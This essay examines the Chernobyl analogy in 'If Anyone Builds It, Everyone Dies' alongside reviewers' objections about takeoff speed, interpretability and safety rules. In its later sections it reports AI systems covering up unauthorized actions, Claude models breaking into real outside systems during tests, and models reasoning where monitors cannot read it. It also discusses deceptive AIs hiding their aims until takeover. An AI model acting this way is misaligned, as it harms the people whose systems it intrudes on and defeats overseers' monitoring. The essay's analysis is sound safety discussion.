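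The claim that the operators ignored the 15-rod rule is also only partly true. They broke it for more than six hours on the morning of 25 April, and Steinberg's commission assumed that they did so deliberately. On the night of the accident the margin fell to eight rods, but they had no timely reading of it. Nobody had told them that the rule protected the emergency shutdown. The rule itself was a poor safety standard, because the shutdown system worked weakly even at 15 rods.

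The evidence supports a narrow margin, probably smaller than the 0.65 percent given on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. That figure applies to pure uranium-235. Unit 4's fuel had produced about half the energy it was designed for, so some of the fissions came from plutonium-239, which yields fewer delayed neutrons. If plutonium accounted for a third of the fissions, the delayed neutron fraction would have been about 0.5 percent. Dyatlov's figures imply a fraction of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 percent, since he puts the steam effect at 2.5 to 3 percent and also at a little over five times the delayed neutron fraction. Every reactor with similar fuel has a margin about this narrow, but the RBMK was unusual in how easily steam could carry it across.

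Calculations support the claim that the surge was too fast for people to stop. In one model, power rose to 31 or 64 times its starting level in 6.5 seconds, depending on small differences in the initial conditions. The conditions for the surge took much longer to develop, and almost an hour passed between the collapse in power and the start of the test. But Steinberg's commission thought that an emergency shutdown from about 00:30 onward would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

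The histories also support the claim that officials were in disbelief after the explosion. Plokhy and Higginbotham both describe managers who kept sending water to the destroyed reactor, even after people who had seen the wreckage told them it was gone. Steinberg compared the event to braking in a car and feeling it accelerate. But disbelief does not explain the Soviet delegation's account in Vienna four months later. The Kurchatov Institute knew about the rods by then, and the delegation chose not to mention them.

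## Reviewers' objections and how well AI is understood

Few reviewers say much about Chernobyl, and none appears to have disputed the book's account of the accident, although the investigators' findings give some reason to do so. Transformer's reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares linger on things they could have skipped, and calls the five pages on reactors "particularly misplaced". *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the first two parts of the book but suggests skipping the third, which contains both chapters that use Chernobyl.

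Other reviewers like the example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, welcomed the book's use of history, including Chernobyl, for lessons about people's attitudes to progress, safety and risk, in a blog post with the same title as the book. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), repeats the four warnings from reactors and accepts the book's conclusion, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". He thinks a good counterargument would have to show that alignment lacks these dangerous features, or that developers have methods they can expect to work. *IABIED Book Review*, a long post on LessWrong, suggests that the reactor's narrow margin might correspond to the difference between an AI that does useful work safely and one that sets off an intelligence explosion.

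The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) objects to the book's list of disasters that people played down, which runs from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. History is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's population crisis and the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K may be a poor example, since a programmer commenting under *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* recalled it as a real danger that people averted, mostly through work done in 1999. Still, a list of warnings that people wrongly ignored can't show how often such warnings are right. Chernobyl is good evidence that officials can fail to believe in a disaster, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will cause one. The Guardian's reviewer does grant that a serial doom-monger can turn out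 to be right.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds historical analogies informative but warns of "mistaken parallels", especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and that someone could respond with a third, such as that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI so far has mostly consisted of fairly harmless chat assistants.

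Later events have undermined that last point. Lindsey (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

### One attempt or many

Most of the remaining objections are about AI in general and don't mention Chernobyl. Several concern the gap between before and after. If developers can learn as they cross that gap, they need to understand less at the start.

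Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, thinks the book's view of AI is too binary. Barak, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI, expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He rewrites the story of Bob, the mock dictator in the book's online supplement. His version has many Bobs, who start as interns, then manage teams, then run a town and later a province. The danger would stay hidden only if every Bob concealed his intentions perfectly while still failing at some of his other tasks. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see increasingly large failures well before one that killed everyone.

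A commenter replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because at some point a failure kills the people who would have learned from it, so whatever they learned earlier has to carry over. Another commenter described how this could go wrong even if progress is smooth. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their aims, and AIs need a much higher level, Y, to take over. Researchers could then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods would have to keep working up to Y. Barak had said earlier that he didn't expect an AI that cares only about taking over the world and is content to wait for a later model to do it.

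The cover-ups Lindsey mentions fit Barak's expectation, since people noticed them long before anything catastrophic happened. But Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training carries over badly between situations developers can test today, success with weaker models is limited evidence about a superintelligence.

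Developers may also have less time between generations than Barak assumed. He cited a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was roughly quadrupling every year. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year.

Barak's one objection directly about reactors is that the book describes nuclear accidents but never the reactors that worked. He accepts that this omission would make sense if AI had a single threshold beyond which everything was lost. The online supplement does discuss a reactor that worked, Fermi's pile in Chicago. A good record can also be misleading, as when Chernobyl's Unit 4 ran for more than two years with a control-rod fault that physicists had found while starting it up.

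Barak accepts that people might see a series of failures, explain them all away and still end up in a very bad situation. The RBMK's history was much like this. The industry had a chance to fix its reactors after the Leningrad accident in 1975 and again after the rod fault was discovered in 1983, but it mostly left them as they were.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects to the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thinks it assumes a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly and sharply from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one shot. By her count, Yudkowsky and Soares spend only two sentences of their introduction on fast takeoff. She adds that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted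 it would spend almost none.

Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies that the number of attempts doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. If astronomers spotted an asteroid so late that there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, a miss would kill everyone, even though engineers already know a lot about spacecraft. Harms considers today's alignment research insufficient, because failures in weaker AIs teach people about an easier problem, but he doesn't consider it irrelevant, which is the view Collier attributes to Yudkowsky. He also points out that the AI in the book's disaster story can't improve itself very much until humanity has lost control.

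Harms is right that a final, unrepeatable test doesn't require a sudden leap. Collier's better point is that gradual progress in AI might provide useful practice for that test, just as engineers who had already deflected several smaller asteroids would have much better odds with the big one.

Reactor physics shows that a smooth change can cross a threshold. Just past ordinary criticality, a reactor's power grows slowly enough for people to control, but just past prompt criticality it grows too fast. The multiplication factors at these two points differ by less than 1 percent, and an operator could pass through every value in between. So Collier can't infer from continuous progress that there is no point at which people lose control. But nobody has shown that AI has such a point, and physicists knew where it was for reactors because they could calculate it.

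Like Collier, Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a clean break. He guesses that they are thinking of human intelligence, which quickly surpassed that of chimpanzees once our ancestors' brains had grown several times larger. He thinks that without such a jump, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence would be too smart and too dangerous to trust. Kraus doubts that anyone can rule out a middle stage in which AI is capable enough to help and still safe enough to use.

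### Experiments and engineering comparisons

Several reviewers wanted more evidence from real AI models. Transformer's reviewer thinks it would have helped the book, because many of the book's concerns have begun to come true. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares theorize without working on the most advanced models themselves. A commenter on that review who has worked in machine learning replied that such experience is less useful than it sounds, because engineers mostly learn how to train better models, which doesn't teach them how to control a superintelligence.

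Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are harsher. They call the book's theory untestable and compare its methods to theology. They also argue that its examples of alien behaviour in AI are really human, since Grok, for instance, called itself Hitler, a real person. They have a stake in the answer, because the essay appears on the website of their company, Mechanize, and opens with critics telling them that their work will destroy the world. Collier, who has no such stake, makes much the same point about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, whose jealousy she considers hardly alien. She adds that such hostility had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users, but agrees that the techniques that fixed it may not work on much more capable systems.

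*IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment that would have supported Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. No test on the training levels could have shown whether the AI had learned to get the coin or to get to the end, because both goals produced the same behaviour there.

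The RBMK's control rods also worked well in ordinary conditions, and their fault became dangerous only when most of them were raised. But the CoinRun researchers could move the coin, see the failure, and then place the coin at random during training, which helps. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that nobody can see in advance.

Another objection is that comparisons with engineering make AI look more fragile than it is. *IABIED Book Review* summarises a post that contrasts neural networks with rockets and secure computer systems. A rocket fails immediately if someone swaps a fuel tank for a fin, but researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance. They can also add or remove a model's abilities by adding or subtracting numbers inside it. Larger networks are often more robust, while a more complicated rocket has more ways to fail.

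These differences are real, but they mostly concern whether a model keeps working. A model could keep all its abilities after rough treatment and still pursue the wrong goal in new conditions. The RBMK also tolerated rough treatment fairly well until its core was in an unusual state.

### What researchers understand about AI models

Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, denies that AI is a mystery. He argues that people wrote the program and know that it finds correlations in data, and that when they say they don't understand it, they only mean that they can't follow billions of calculations. Barak also thinks the book draws too sharp a line between systems people grow and systems they craft. Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, which is why people keep finding security holes in it, but Microsoft can still shape it and people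 can use it.

Davies is right that people understand the program, but Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast with Chernobyl is about prediction. Soviet physicists knew how neutrons behave, but they hadn't properly worked out what the core would do in the conditions on the night of the accident, which the crew needed to know. Knowing that a model finds correlations is a bit like knowing how neutrons behave, and a developer can't predict from that whether the model will break into somebody's computer.

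Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their whole argument on how poorly AI is understood, either. In a passage that Davies quotes, they write that the challenges "would look terrifying even if we understood the laws of intelligence". Chernobyl fits that claim better than it fits a simple contrast between people who understood their machine and people who don't understand theirs.

One commenter under Barak's post said that near-zero failure on safety tests within a model's abilities would make them more hopeful, as would a full explanation of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since moved away from full explanations. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they could measure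 progress.

A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Part of the reason is that models may be doing more of their reasoning where developers can't read it. Developers can check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it runs monitors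 based on them, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The team also investigates what a model was "thinking" when something went wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

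Investigators of an AI incident can run the same model again under slightly different conditions, which is a big advantage over those at Chernobyl. But the Kurchatov Institute could use established reactor physics to find the explanation that fitted the data, while Anthropic's researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which other situations would make a model behave the same way.

The claim that nobody has a full theory of what goes on inside an AI still looks right at the end of 2026. But "nobody understands" is too strong, because researchers can read some of a model's internal activity and sometimes trace the cause of a failure. The changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's team changed course partly because interpretability had become useful for everyday safety work.

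### Written safety rules

By January 2025, when Yudkowsky complained that AI companies had no equivalent of Chernobyl's 15-rod rule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks. Their rules tied stronger safeguards to tests of what a model could do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic also sets itself safety goals with dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal from February 2026 about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find them through a bug bounty programme with hundreds of participants. It wanted an internal method that could find at least as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants together, and had "moderate confidence" of managing this by January 2027. It finished in October 2026, after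 building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

A goal like this is specific, and Anthropic can fail to meet it. But the rod limit concerned the state of the reactor itself, while Anthropic's goal compares one way of finding jailbreaks with another, so meeting it doesn't reveal how many jailbreaks both have missed. The goal also concerns people who misuse a model, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about what the model itself would do.

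Tests of dangerous abilities leave a similar gap. They can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but not when it would do so without permission. This is like knowing how much energy a reactor core could release without knowing how close it is to prompt criticality.

The 15-rod rule wasn't a very good safety rule either, but physicists could calculate how an emergency shutdown would behave at different margins, and the authorities raised the minimum after the accident. An AI company could also tighten its rules after an accident, but without a theory of how its models fail, it would have to guess by how much.
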